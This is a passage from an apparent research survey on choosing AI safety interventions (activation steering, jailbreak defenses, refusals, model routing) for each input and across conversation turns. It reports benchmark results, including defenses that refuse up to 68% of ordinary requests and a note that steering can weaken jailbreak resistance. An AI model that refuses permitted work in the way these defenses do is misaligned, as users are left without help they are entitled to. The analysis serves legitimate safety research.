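Conditional activation steering, the gates of Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, and CAM-Steer all act on the estimated risk of an input rather than the effect of steering. Each measures how much the activations resemble those from harmful or toxic text, then applies a rule fixed in advance. A switch, a dial and a weighted mixture differ in how finely they respond to that resemblance. If steering doesn't work on a certain kind of harmful prompt, or makes the model handle it worse, none of these systems can detect this while running.

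Value-filtered decoding does compare alternatives, but only candidates for the next token. For each candidate, Einbinder and colleagues estimate the probability of a safe ending. They train the estimator on how responses turned out, whereas Lee and colleagues fit their condition to labels on prompts. But the estimate covers only safety, and it is calculated as if the unmodified model will write everything after the next token, when in fact the filter will still be running. An operator therefore cannot use it to determine whether a particular conversation would go better with or without the filter.

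RePolicy compares the results of different attempts during training. Once trained, it selects policies without estimating how good its verdict would be under the others. The shutdown system with five strengths doesn't need such an estimate because it runs the alternatives and checks the results. This is practical when there are few alternatives and the effect appears immediately in the model's output.

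Only SafeCtrl-RL has a component that predicts a result for every option on its menu, given the history so far, and picks the option with the highest prediction. This is the structure that the theory of treatment regimes prescribes. But the menu consists of eleven ways of rewriting the same instruction, which are much more alike than refusing, steering and switching models. Choosing well makes less difference when the options are similar, which may be part of the reason the selector gained so little.

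## Do inputs differ enough for selection to pay?

Choosing an intervention for each input is worthwhile only if different inputs need different interventions. SafeCtrl-RL's small lead over the best single strategy could mean that its selector was poor or that there was little to gain from selection. An operator should improve a poor selector but drop it if there is little to gain. Researchers can often tell which problem they have before building a selector by measuring how each intervention performs across many inputs.

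### Effects that change direction

An intervention can help some inputs more than others and still be the right choice for all of them. Statisticians call this a quantitative interaction. *Assessing subgroup effects with binary data* cites a large meta-analysis in which the drug tamoxifen helped women with early breast cancer whether or not their tumors had estrogen receptors, but helped more when they did. On that evidence alone, a doctor would prescribe it to both groups.

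In a qualitative interaction, the ranking itself changes, so that treatment A is better than B for some patients and worse for others. Only this kind, as Dusseldorp, Doove and van Mechelen (2015), in *Quint*, explain, gives a doctor reason to treat the groups differently. The most that selection can gain is

E[max over *a* of E[Y(a) | X]] − max over *a* of E[Y(a)]

which is the value of the best possible selector minus the value of the best fixed intervention.

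With two interventions, the calculation is simple. Suppose that A is better on average, but that B is better for a share *s* of the inputs, by an average of δ. The best selector then gains *s* × δ over always using A. If B is better for 10% of inputs by 0.2, that comes to 0.02. Now suppose a real selector recognizes 80% of those inputs, but also switches 5% of the others to B, where B is worse by 0.3. It gains 0.016 from its correct switches and loses 0.0135 from its mistakes, which leaves almost nothing. (All these numbers are invented.)

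Dusseldorp and colleagues wrote software, also called Quint, that searches the results of randomized trials for qualitative interactions. It repeatedly splits patients by characteristics they had before treatment to find one group that does better with A and another that does better with B. Patients for whom the choice makes little difference can go into a third group. The software favors splits that produce large groups and large differences, which correspond to *s* and δ. In one trial, which compared a nutrition program with an education program for women recovering from breast cancer, the software split the women first by how optimistic they were. The confidence interval for one of the resulting subgroups included zero, so even the direction of the effect was uncertain. Such uncertainty is common, and according to *Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials*, two frequently used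 tests for qualitative interactions are biased and not very powerful, so they can easily miss real ones.

The ranking of safety interventions certainly changes with risk, since answering is better than refusing for the nurse who asks about nerve agents but worse for the poisoner. A risk score can handle that case. A more elaborate selector is useful only if the ranking also changes among inputs with similar risk, like the question about doses and the half-built exploit in the first section's invented table.

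### Steering that backfires

Activation steering provides some of the clearest evidence that one intervention can both help and harm. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested steering on 40 collections of multiple-choice questions, most covering one trait each, such as a preference for immediate rewards. To make each steering vector, they took the model's activations at the answer that showed the trait, subtracted its activations at the other answer, and averaged the differences over many questions.

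They then added the vector to one layer at seven strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5. At each strength, they measured how much the model favored the answer that showed the trait. The slope of a line fitted to the seven points measures how well steering works on that question. If the slope is negative, steering pushes the model away from the intended answer.

For every trait, the slopes varied widely between questions, and some were negative. In several collections, steering backfired on almost half the questions. Tan and colleagues read the model's scores for both answers directly instead of sampling one, so random variation in the model's answers does not explain these differences. Doing nothing is better on the questions where steering backfires, so this is a qualitative interaction.

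Much of the variation between questions had little to do with the trait, however. The model was easier to steer on some collections when the desired answer was labeled A and on others when it was labeled B, and generally easier to steer toward "Yes" than toward "No". This happened even though the researchers had balanced the labels when making the vectors. The labels accounted for much of the variation in some collections, while in others most of it remained unexplained. A selector trained on these results might learn to use the answer labels, which ordinary conversations don't have. The two models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B, are also several generations old, so the finding shows that steering can backfire but not how often it does in current models.

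Later work on Llama 2 found the same pattern. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* compares vectors made with seven types of prompt and reports that all seven worked on average, but each often had the opposite of the intended effect on individual inputs. A master's thesis by Braun (2026), *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looks for the cause in the activations of 36 sets of questions. Steering was more reliable when the differences between paired answers pointed in roughly the same direction, and when the activations for the two kinds of answer overlapped less along the steering vector. Braun explains this by arguing that some behaviors are too complex to describe with a single direction.

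An operator can check both properties before using a vector. Because these properties describe a whole behavior, they help the operator decide whether steering should be one of the available interventions, but not which inputs to steer.

Whether steering or instructions work better can also depend on the behavior the operator wants. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, tried to produce 50 behaviors in Llama 3.1 8B, once by steering and once with a plain instruction, and had GPT-4.1 score the results from 0 to 100. Steering scored slightly higher than instructions for personality traits (90.8 against 87.9) and for undesirable behaviors such as deception (71.3 against 69.4), but far lower for imitating public figures such as Marie Curie (51.4 against 89.1).

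These scores measure only how strongly the behavior appeared. Over all the trials, steered answers averaged 49.3 for coherence, compared with about 88 for instructed ones, and their relevance to the question was also much lower. If Y included the quality of the answer, steering's three-point advantage on personality traits would probably disappear, and an instruction would be the better choice in every category. A change in ranking on one measure may not be a change in ranking on the outcome that matters. (Steering can also weaken a model's resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around its safety training.)

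### Choosing layers for each input

If steering helps some inputs and harms others, a selector could steer each input differently. Nelwan and Wicaksono (2026), in *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models*, tested how much this helps when the selector chooses which layers to steer. Their two models, Llama 3 8B and Aya Expanse 8B, each have 32 layers, which allows 4,960 sets of three. That is few enough that they could try every set on every test input and find the best one for each input.

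The test inputs were statements about six traits, which the model had to accept or reject with "Yes" or "No". For the trait "desire to create allies", the answer to "I hate helping others" that matches the trait is "No". The researchers measured how many percentage points steering added to the probability of the matching answer. They focused on movable inputs, where the unsteered model gave the matching answer a probability below 99%. Only 58% of inputs were movable on Llama and 20% on Aya, so steering could add almost nothing on most of Aya's inputs.

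Their learned selector is a small neural network that takes a numerical summary of the prompt as input and ranks the layers. Unlike a risk classifier, it is trained on the measured effects of the alternatives, which the researchers obtained by steering each layer separately for every training prompt. It is therefore close to the kind of selector recommended in the theory of treatment regimes, at least for a single decision.

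Averaged over six traits and two ways of setting the strength, this selector gained 26.3 points on Llama, while the fixed set of three layers that had worked best on the training prompts gained 22.6. On Aya, the averages were 13.8 points for the selector and 13.4 for the fixed set.

They also tried a much simpler rule. A classifier predicts whether "Yes" or "No" is the matching answer, and each prediction has one fixed set of layers. The table gives the average gain in percentage points on movable inputs at full steering strength, calculated from the paper's results for the six traits.

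| How the three layers are chosen | Llama | Aya |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed set for every input | 25.4 | 15.9 |
| Learned ranking for each input | 30.3 | 15.3 |
| Two fixed sets, chosen by predicted answer | 30.1 | 20.8 |
| Best set for each input, found by trying all 4,960 | 32.5 | 21.7 |

Inputs clearly differ, because the best set for each input beats the best fixed set by about seven points on Llama and six on Aya. But two fixed sets are enough to get about two-thirds of that gain on Llama and more than four-fifths on Aya. The learned ranking does equally well on Llama but gains nothing on Aya.

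Nelwan and Wicaksono then added a gate, a step that decides how many layers to steer. With the gate, the two fixed sets matched or beat the learned ranking in 19 of 24 comparisons. The comparison was somewhat uneven because finding the two sets took 155 times as many model runs as preparing the learned ranking. With equal numbers of runs, the two sets still did better in all 12 comparisons on Aya but did worse in 8 of 12 on Llama.

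The simple rule works because a fixed set of layers tends to push every answer the same way. One fixed set that Nelwan and Wicaksono studied raised the probability of the matching answer when it was "Yes" but lowered it when it was "No". With five layers, the set turned 249 correct answers wrong and corrected only 228. The qualitative interaction in this experiment is therefore large, but most of it depends on one fact about the input, which a classifier got wrong on only 3.4% of tests. A request in an ordinary conversation has no "Yes" or "No" to predict, so it is uncertain whether an equally convenient fact exists for safety.

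Selection also cannot help when none of the available interventions works. On 206 test inputs, the unsteered model strongly favored the wrong answer. On 155 of those (75%), none of the methods the researchers tried changed the answer, including the search through all 4,960 sets. A different strength or kind of intervention might have worked. For inputs like these, adding more options would help more than improving the selector.

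### Comparing whole defenses

A safety menu offers more varied options than layers, which are very similar to one another. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares eleven defenses against jailbreaks on six open models. The paper measures how often each model complied with unsafe questions and refused safe ones, how well it did on tests of knowledge and reasoning, and how much extra computation it needed. GPT-4o-mini judged whether the answers were refusals.

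The table shows some of the results for Llama 3.1 8B. Self-Defend makes the model examine a request before it answers. LlamaGuard is a separate model that checks the answer. SmoothLLM runs the model on several altered versions of the prompt, and the perplexity filter rejects text that a language model finds improbable. All figures are percentages, and the last four columns show how often the answers were correct.

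| Defense | Unsafe questions accepted | Ordinary requests refused | School math | Health | Law | Harder math |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 | 1.6 | 81 | 53 | 31 | 48 |
| Self-Defend | 1.5 | 4.4 | 81 | 14 | 30 | 47 |
| LlamaGuard | 6.0 | 2.8 | 81 | 15 | 9 | 48 |
| SmoothLLM | 7.0 | 1.6 | 55 | 51 | 31 | 38 |
| Perplexity filter | 7.0 | 42.9 | 81 | 53 | 31 | 48 |

The ranking of defenses changes with the subject. LlamaGuard is much better than SmoothLLM for mathematics and much worse for health and law. A selector that used LlamaGuard for mathematics and SmoothLLM for everything else would lose almost no accuracy. But it would be of little use, because neither defense lowers the acceptance of unsafe questions by more than 1.5 points, and using no defense is at least as accurate in every subject. Selection is useful only if the best option changes between inputs.

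Self-Defend is a more promising case. It reduces unsafe answers by four-fifths and barely affects accuracy on mathematics or law questions, but accuracy on health questions collapses. An operator might therefore use it for everything except health. It is unclear whether this would work, because Zhang and colleagues report a single average for unsafe questions and don't say how many of the prevented answers were about health. If most were, exempting health questions would remove most of the protection.

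A rule made for one model may also fail on another. On Mistral 7B, Self-Defend lowered the score in school mathematics from 55% to 1% and refused 68% of ordinary requests. On DeepSeek's model, PriorityGoal, which adds an instruction to put safety first, had the lowest rate of unsafe answers of any defense, 7.5% compared with 18.1% without a defense. On Llama, it raised the rate from 7.5% to 25.6%. Like the differences between models in the SafeCtrl-RL results, these large differences are a reason to choose a defense for each model, not for each input.

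Zhang and colleagues report that the perplexity filter refused 43% to 45% of ordinary requests on all six models and lowered the acceptance of unsafe questions by at most 3.5 points. These figures make it hard to accept their advice that such simple filters are often the safest default for general-purpose assistants because they preserve accuracy and add little overhead. Response time and energy use also affect the ranking. SmoothLLM increased both by more than 400% on Llama, so an operator who includes them in Y would seldom choose it, even where it is as accurate as the alternatives.

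### The best a selector could do

Averages for whole subjects can miss differences between individual inputs, so researchers often calculate how well a perfect selector, called an oracle, would do. They run every option on every test question and count a question as solved if any option solved it. The oracle gap is the difference between the oracle's score and the score of the best fixed option, and it is supposed to show how much selection could improve results.

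Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026), in *Opportunity Is Not Realizability*, point out that an oracle knows more than any selector can. It knows the results, while a selector knows only what is available before the answer, called X in the first section. In that section's notation, the best fixed intervention, the best possible selector and the oracle are always in this order:

max over *a* of E[Y(a)] ≤ E[max over *a* of E[Y(a) | X]] ≤ E[max over *a* of Y(a)]

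The middle value is the most that a learned selector can achieve, so operators would most like to know it, but it is also the hardest to measure. It could still be high when a selector fails, because a better selector might use information in X that the failed one missed.

Chance alone can produce a large oracle gap. Suppose two interventions each succeed half the time on every input, independently of each other. Researchers who run each one once per input will find that both fail on a quarter of the inputs, so the oracle appears to succeed on 75%. No real selector can exceed 50%, because nothing about the input indicates which intervention will succeed. The best fixed intervention also reaches 50%, so selection gains nothing despite the apparent 25-point gap.

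The effect grows with the length of the menu. If *a* succeeds on an input with probability pₐ and the results are independent, the oracle's chance of success is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₘ)

for a menu of *m* items. Chen (2026), in *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?*, gives the example of ten models that each succeed 10% of the time. The oracle then succeeds 65% of the time, although no choice of a single model can do better than 10%.

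The oracle's score depends on both the interventions' success rates and how often they succeed together. Two interventions that each succeed half the time give an oracle score of 50% if they always succeed together, and 100% if one succeeds exactly when the other fails. An oracle score therefore means little unless researchers also state how they drew and combined the results.

Chen measured the inflation in practice, using 11 open models that had each answered every question in three tests 30 times. For each question, Chen compared the highest success rate of any single model with the probability that at least one of the 11 would succeed, assuming independence. The probability was higher than the best single model's rate by 0.4 percentage points for school mathematics, 3.5 for competition mathematics and 5.1 for graduate-level science. These gaps are modest partly because the models ran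 at a low temperature, which makes their answers vary less. Inflation would be larger for a system whose answers vary more.

### Testing whether the gap is real

One remedy is to run every option many times on each input and score the oracle by the highest success rate. In the example with two interventions, the oracle would then correctly score 50%. But researchers have to estimate the success rates from a limited number of runs, and picking the highest estimate favors options that did well by luck, which tends to overstate the oracle's success rate. This bias, called the winner's curse, probably affected the result for SafeCtrl-RL's eleven strategies.

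Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (2026), in *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage*, tested how much of an oracle gap differences in random seed can explain. They trained five versions of one model that processes images and text. All five trained on the same 400 geometry problems and differed only in the seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. Each version then attempted 240 new problems 16 times each. A version "covered" a problem if it succeeded on at least 10% of attempts, which meant at least two of the 16. An oracle that picked the best version for each problem covered 27 more of the 240 problems than the best single version, a gap of 0.113.

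Luck could produce such a gap. If all five versions solve a certain problem 5% of the time, none truly reaches the 10% threshold, but each still has a 19% chance of two or more successes in 16 attempts. There is a 65% chance that at least one of the five does this, in which case the oracle would count the problem as covered.

To measure the effect on the real data, Cakiroglu and colleagues shuffled the 80 results for each problem and reassigned them to the five versions in groups of 16. This preserves each problem's difficulty but removes any real difference between the versions. Over many shuffles, the average gap was 0.096, which leaves only 0.017 of the observed 0.113 unexplained. A gap as large as the observed one appeared in 7.4% of the shuffles. A stricter test, which also preserved each version's total number of successes, gave a similar result.

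They also checked this by using eight of the attempts to choose the best version for each problem and the other eight to score it. This removes the winner's curse, since luck in the attempts used for choosing does not carry over to the others. The gap fell to 0.020.

The versions may still have differed on some problems, because in simulations with a true gap of about 0.05, the tests detected it only half the time. With 64 attempts per problem, they would have detected it 90% of the time. When the researchers made 64 new attempts with the real versions, the gap was 0.058, compared with 0.047 expected from chance. Any real advantage was probably small, and none of the selectors they trained produced a detectable improvement.

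Selectors may also fail to exploit a gap that is real. When Cakiroglu and colleagues added five versions of a smaller model to the original five, one of their tests found clear evidence of real differences among the ten, but the selectors still gained nothing. The researchers then altered the results so that a feature of the problem determined which version did best. With this change, a selector recovered 0.079 of a gap of 0.146, so their method can find an advantage that depends on such a feature.

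They also derived how accurate a selector must be. It can make a difference only on problems that some versions cover and others do not. Let D be the share of such problems, L the oracle gap, and *e* the selector's error rate on them. Its gain over the best single version is

L − D × e

so it has to keep *e* below L/D. In the geometry test, the versions disagreed on 56 of the 240 problems, and the best single version covered 29 of those 56. A selector would have to pick a successful version for more than 29, or 52%, just to beat a rule that ignores the problem. If the oracle gap is inflated, the real requirement is stricter.

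The gap is larger with more varied models, and it does not come from repeated sampling. Shihab and colleagues ran eight small models from six families on four standard tests. The oracle beat the best single model by 9.7 to 30.7 points. All four confidence intervals stay above zero, even after accounting for choosing the best model from the same results. Yet the best selector gained only 1.4 to 2.6 points, or 7.5% to 14.4% of the gap. They could not show that even the best of eleven preselected rules beat a fixed model, but with at most 300 questions per test, they could not rule out a useful gain either.

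Some of the missing 86% to 93% was probably never available to the selectors, so these percentages don't measure how badly they performed. The models answered each question once, without random sampling, so repeating the test should give much the same answers. But three of the four tests were multiple choice, and a model that does not know the answer may still pick it. If eight models guessed independently among four options, at least one would be right 90% of the time. The oracle's score includes all those correct guesses, which a selector has no way to predict.

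The part of the gap that selectors can capture may also be simple to capture. Lee (2026), in *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, gave 294 questions to 14 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. The questions covered seven types of task, such as mathematics, coding and extracting data from documents, and each appeared in Korean, English and Hindi. Lee ran the test twice with identical settings and randomness set to zero, yet 5.4% of the 4,116 scores changed between runs, so an advantage of a few questions may be due to chance.

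Lee then counted an answer as correct only if the model got it right both times. The best single model answered 245 questions correctly, and it missed 29 that at least one other model answered correctly. A fixed table that assigned one model to each type of task gained 21 of the 29. Taking the language into account gained two more, leaving six for a more sophisticated selector to gain.

The figure of 21 is too high, because Lee chose the best model for each type of task using the same questions that measured the gain. There were only 14 different questions per type, each in three languages, so the winner's curse applies here too. The best fixed model was also hard to identify, since five models ranked first depending on the scoring rule and language. Still, the result resembles Nelwan and Wicaksono's finding with two sets of layers, that a rule based on one easily recognized property of the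 input achieves most of the possible gain. Anthropic uses a rule of this kind when it chooses the fallback model by subject, and any selector that estimates effects for individual messages should have to beat it.

These studies measure oracle gaps for choosing among models, or versions of a model, that try to solve the same problem. They do not measure how much an operator would gain by choosing among refusal, an instruction, steering and a stricter model. That gain could be much larger, because these interventions differ far more from each other than five copies of a geometry model do. It could also be small, if the stricter model is the best choice for nearly every risky message.

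The methods do carry over. An operator could run every intervention on stored messages, as the first section described, but repeat each one at least 16 times per message. It could then use half of the runs to choose the best intervention for each message and the other half to score that choice. It could compare that score with the scores of the best fixed intervention and of a table with one intervention per subject, both chosen on separate messages. Shuffling the results across interventions would show how large a gap to expect from chance, but only if the shuffle preserves each intervention's overall performance. Otherwise the overall difference in performance between refusing and answering would count as evidence that inputs differ.

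Repeated runs cannot correct for a biased judge, because its errors appear in both halves of the data and look like a real advantage. People would need to check a sample of the messages on which the ranking appears to change.

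## When does the choice at one turn change what is best at the next?

An operator can rerun a stored message under every intervention, but this compares only the model's answers to that message. In a real conversation the user often writes again, and the next message may depend on which intervention the selector chose. A refusal can therefore be the best response to one message and still lead to a worse conversation. A selector that treats each message as a separate problem does not account for this effect.

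### Choosing for one turn only

Computer scientists call the easier problem a contextual bandit. In each round, the selector receives a context x, picks an item from the menu and observes a reward for that item alone. Its choice doesn't affect the next context, so the best rule is to pick the item with the highest expected reward for x. This rule is the d* of the first section. The selector has to learn it by trial and error, balancing use of the item that has done best on similar inputs against trying others to learn more about them.

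*Action Centered Contextual Bandits* (Greenewald, Tewari and colleagues, 2017) describes contextual bandits as a middle ground between very simple bandit methods and full reinforcement learning, which also learns how each action changes later situations. Contextual bandits suit routers well. *Adaptive LLM Routing under Budget Constraints* (Panda, Magazine and colleagues, 2025) treats each query as one round. Its router starts from data on which answers people prefer, then improves from feedback on the models it picks, without having to run every model on every query.

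Poon, Dai and colleagues, in *Online Multi-LLM Selection via Contextual Bandits Under Unstructured Context Evolution*, a paper for the 2026 AAAI conference, use a contextual bandit even though the choices do affect each other. Their system sends a query to one of six models. If the user is not satisfied, the failed answer becomes part of the prompt and the system picks again, up to four times in all. The second prompt is

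x₂ = g(x₁, a₁, R₁, r₁)

where a₁ is the chosen model, R₁ its answer, r₁ the user's verdict, and g whatever process turns these into the next prompt, including the user's own edits. Poon and colleagues argue that predicting g would take reasoning at the level of a language model. They therefore treat it as unlearnable and do not plan ahead.

At each step, their basic algorithm picks the model with the highest value of

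x·θₐ + α·√(xᵀMₐ⁻¹x)

The first term is the predicted satisfaction, calculated from the weights θₐ that the algorithm has estimated for model *a*. The second is a bonus for uncertainty, scaled by α. Mₐ summarizes the prompts that model *a* has already received, so the bonus is large when few of them resembled x.

Poon and colleagues measure success by "myopic regret", the expected satisfaction from the best model for the current prompt minus that from the model the algorithm chose. They prove that total regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of decisions, so the average regret per decision shrinks toward zero. But myopic regret compares models only on the current prompt, so an algorithm can have none and still lead users toward prompts that no model handles well.

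On four tests of knowledge and mathematics, with correct answers used as a proxy for user satisfaction, the algorithm averaged 72.0%, compared with 64.3% for the best earlier router. Some of this lead comes from letting the new algorithm switch models after a failure, while the earlier routers had to retry their first choice. The new algorithm solved only 47.9% on the first attempt. A variant that plans how to use the budget for a whole query reached 74.8%. The paper gives this variant 60.4% on AIME, a mathematics competition, which looks too high. The six models' individual success rates add up to 60%, so even an oracle could hardly do better than that on a first attempt. The individual rates probably come from a different set-up.

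The argument against planning also seems too strong. A selector that plans ahead needs to predict only the average outcome after each choice, not the words of the next prompt. That average may depend on something as coarse as whether the next message is clear or ambiguous. Poon and colleagues themselves suggest limited planning when a reliable simplified description of the changing prompt exists.

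### A regime for two turns

Let X₁ be the information available at the first turn and A₁ the intervention the selector chooses. X₂ is everything new that arrives before the second choice, such as the model's answer, a judge's score and the user's next message. The two histories are

H₁ = X₁

H₂ = (X₁, A₁, X₂)

A regime d = (d₁, d₂) is a pair of rules, where d₁ takes the history H₁ and returns an intervention, and d₂ does the same with H₂. The available interventions may depend on the history. *Q- and A-Learning Methods for Estimating Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (Schulte, Tsiatis and colleagues, 2014) accounts for the fact that some options would be unethical or impossible for some patients. An operator might likewise rule out passing a message through once a user has said that they intend to kill themselves. The best regime is chosen from those that respect such limits, so it can change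 if the limits change.

Potential outcomes now come in two layers. X₂(a₁) is what would arrive at the second turn after intervention a₁, and Y(a₁, a₂) is the final outcome after both interventions. To find the outcome Y(d) of a regime for one conversation, follow its rules in order:

a₁ = d₁(X₁), then a₂ = d₂(X₁, a₁, X₂(a₁)), which gives Y(d) = Y(a₁, a₂)

The value of a regime d is V(d) = E[Y(d)], the average outcome over all conversations. *A tutorial on optimal dynamic treatment regimes* (Wang and Tom, 2025) defines the optimal regime as the one with the highest value.

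Even small problems allow many regimes. Richardson and Rotnitzky (2014), in *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins*, give the example of HIV patients who either get or do not get a drug at each of two times. Between the two, a doctor checks whether their CD4 count, a sign of immune health, is high or low. This allows eight regimes, four that ignore the count and four that use it, such as "treat everyone at first, and continue only if the count is still low". With five interventions at each turn and ten kinds of second message, there would be 5 × 5¹⁰ regimes, or about 49 million, even if all the first messages were alike.

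Backward induction finds the best plan without comparing every possible plan. It starts at the last turn and finds the best intervention for each possible history. It then goes back one turn and finds the intervention with the best total, assuming that the selector will choose the best intervention afterwards.

### An example with two turns

Suppose a user asks about something with both harmless and dangerous uses. The selector can refuse or give a guided answer, in which a safety instruction restricts the model to the harmless uses. Each turn gets one score that combines safety and helpfulness, and Y is the sum of the scores from the two turns. All the numbers here are invented.

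At turn 1, refusing scores 8 and a guided answer scores 7. Every user then writes again. 60% of users send an ambiguous rewording after a refusal, compared with 20% after a guided answer. The rest send a clear message. The scores at turn 2 depend on which kind of message arrives.

| Second message | Guided answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 9 | 5 |
| Ambiguous | 4 | 5 |

Working backward, the best choice at turn 2 is to guide a clear message, for 9 points, and refuse an ambiguous one, for 5. The totals are then

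refuse first: 8 + 0.4 × 9 + 0.6 × 5 = 14.6

guide first: 7 + 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 5 = 15.2

Refusing looks better at turn 1 but is worse overall. The next table gives the values of all eight regimes.

| Rule for the second message | After refusing first | After guiding first |
|---|---|---|
| Guide if clear, refuse if ambiguous | 14.6 | 15.2 |
| Always guide | 14.0 | 15.0 |
| Always refuse | 13.0 | 12.0 |
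| Refuse if clear, guide if ambiguous | 12.4 | 11.8 |

Over two turns, a selector that takes the highest score available at each turn refuses first and ends with 14.6. Giving a guided answer every time, regardless of the messages, would have scored 15.0. This could not happen with a single turn, because the best possible selector is never worse than the best fixed intervention.

The best regime scores 0.2 higher than always guiding, because only 20% of second messages are ambiguous after a guided answer and refusing each of them gains one point. The improvement from 14.6 to 15.2 comes entirely from the better first intervention, since both regimes treat the second message the same way. Always guiding achieves two-thirds of that improvement without a selector.

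The calculation has to run backward because the best first intervention depends on what the selector will do next. The table also shows this: if the selector were always going to refuse the second message, refusing first would be better, 13.0 against 12.0.

Whether refusing or guiding is better at turn 1 depends on how strongly users react. With the best choices at turn 2, an ambiguous message leads to a score 4 points lower than a clear one. Refusing scores 1 point more than guiding at turn 1, so guiding first is better overall only if it lowers the share of ambiguous messages at turn 2 by more than 25 percentage points. In the example, it lowers the share by 40 percentage points.

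### How real conversations develop

There is some evidence that users' reactions to one intervention affect which intervention is best next. According to *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026), a chatbot that repeats a refusal word for word stalls the conversation, and the user either escalates or leaves. The study recommends following a refusal with something that moves the conversation forward, such as acknowledging the person's point of view or proposing a next step. An identical second refusal may therefore be a worse intervention than the first.

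Simulations suggest that scoring one turn at a time can lead a system to pick the wrong answer. In *MultiScale Contextual Bandits for Long Term Objectives* (Rastogi, Saito and Joachims, 2025), a language model played users such as a child or an expert in five-turn chats. Some answers were acceptable individually but harmful over the whole conversation. A system that learned from a verdict on all five turns did better than the fixed trade-offs between helpfulness and harmlessness tested against it. Language models supplied both the users and the final verdicts, so the results show that the problem can arise but don't show how common it is among people.

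*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. A simulated user asks for code that splits a text file into words. One answer supplies a program at once, with steps the user didn't request, and another asks questions about what the user wants. A judge of immediate helpfulness prefers the program, but a reward that covers the next two or three turns is much higher for the questions, because they lead to a program that works.

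Wu and colleagues calculate such a reward by having a language model play the user for the next few turns and scoring the resulting conversation. In tests on writing documents, looking one to three turns ahead worked better than scoring the answer alone, and two turns gave a good balance between benefit and cost. When 201 people wrote documents with an AI assistant, training with this reward raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time they spent by 10.4%. This is better evidence than simulation alone, but participants had to continue for at least eight turns, and none of the tasks concerned safety.

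The most relevant safety study is *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, in which Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots in September 2026. Each conversation began with the user disclosing suicidal thoughts. Whenever a chatbot recommended outside help, such as a crisis line, the user declined, up to ten times.

In 99.7% of the conversations, the first reply recommended outside help, so a single-turn test would have rated the chatbots almost equal. But when users refused, Claude Opus 5.5 kept recommending help through an average of 0.01 refusals, and Gemini 3.7 Flash through 9.94. In all five cases where the researchers could compare two versions of a chatbot, the newer one stopped recommending help sooner.

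Persistence is not clearly better. Gemini 3.7 Flash repeated its recommendation but seldom asked whether the user was safe once the subject had changed. The four Claude models asked about safety in nearly every reply but rarely recommended outside help. Only 2% of the replies that urged people to get help asked what was stopping them, although suicide prevention training programs teach people to ask this.

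We cannot tell from Nepal and colleagues' study which approach works, because its scripted user declined in the same words whatever the chatbot wrote. The study measures how chatbots respond to users. To choose a regime, an operator also needs to know how many people accept help, leave or become more distressed after each kind of reply. These rates correspond to the 60% and 20% in the example.

### From records to values

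An operator would have to estimate those percentages from past conversations, each of which shows the result of only one sequence of interventions. Schulte et al. and Wang and Tom set out the conditions under which such conversations are enough to make the estimates.

Consistency means that the record shows the potential outcomes for the interventions that actually took place:

if A₁ = a₁, then X₂ = X₂(a₁); if also A₂ = a₂, then Y = Y(a₁, a₂)

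This assumption can fail when one label covers several interventions. If "refusal" sometimes means one curt sentence and sometimes an explanation with an alternative, Y(refusal) has no single meaning, and an estimate from one mixture of refusals won't apply to another.

Sequential ignorability means that, among conversations with the same recorded history, the choice of intervention is unrelated to how the conversation would have gone under each option. With ⊥ for "is independent of" and | for "given",

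A₁ ⊥ {X₂(a₁), Y(a₁, a₂)} | H₁

A₂ ⊥ Y(a₁, a₂) | H₂

for every a₁ and a₂. Doctors often act on impressions that they never write down, which breaks this condition. An automated selector has an advantage here, since its operator can record everything it uses. But the condition also fails if a user picks the intervention, as when OpenAI let people choose between waiting for a check and retrying on a weaker model. People who wait may differ from people who retry in ways that no log contains. As Schulte and colleagues point out, randomizing the interventions guarantees the condition, while without randomization the data cannot confirm it.

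Positivity means that every permitted intervention had some chance of being the one chosen, for every history that can occur:

P(A₁ = a₁ | H₁) > 0 and P(A₂ = a₂ | H₂) > 0

A selector that always refuses a certain kind of message violates this, because its records contain no examples of the alternative.

Another assumption is that an intervention in one conversation does not affect the outcome of another. It fails if someone who gets a refusal opens a new chat and tries again. The operator could then treat all of that person's chats as one long conversation.

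Under these conditions, the value of a regime follows from a result that Robins published in 1986, the g-formula. For two turns it is

V(d) = Σ P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁, a₁) · E[Y | x₁, a₁, x₂, a₂]

where the sum runs over all values of x₁ and x₂, and the regime supplies a₁ = d₁(x₁) and a₂ = d₂(x₁, a₁, x₂). Each factor describes something an operator can observe. Ignorability and consistency allow conversations that received a₁ to stand for all conversations with the same history, and positivity ensures that there are some.

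The probability of a complete recorded conversation would have two more factors, P(a₁ | x₁) and P(a₂ | x₁, a₁, x₂), for how the old selector chose its interventions. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains that removing them gives the g-formula, because the new regime no longer leaves the interventions to chance. In the example, guiding first and then refusing only ambiguous messages gives a total of 7 + 9 = 16 with probability 0.8 and 7 + 5 = 12 with probability 0.2, so the expected total is 12.8 + 2.4 = 15.2, as before.

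Comparing only conversations with the same kind of second message gives the wrong answer about which first choice is better. Assuming the best choice at turn 2, conversations with a clear second message total 17 if they began with a refusal and 16 if they began with a guided answer. With an ambiguous second message, the totals are 13 and 12. Refusing first looks better by one point in both groups, but it is worse by 0.6 overall because it makes an ambiguous second message more likely, an effect that comparing within groups leaves out.

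Robins noticed the same problem in medical data. Smoking causes emphysema, which affects both whether people keep smoking and how long they live. Richardson and Rotnitzky explain that the standard analysis of the time could give misleading results whether or not it adjusted for emphysema. For safety interventions, the g-formula avoids this problem by weighting each kind of second message by how often it follows the first intervention.

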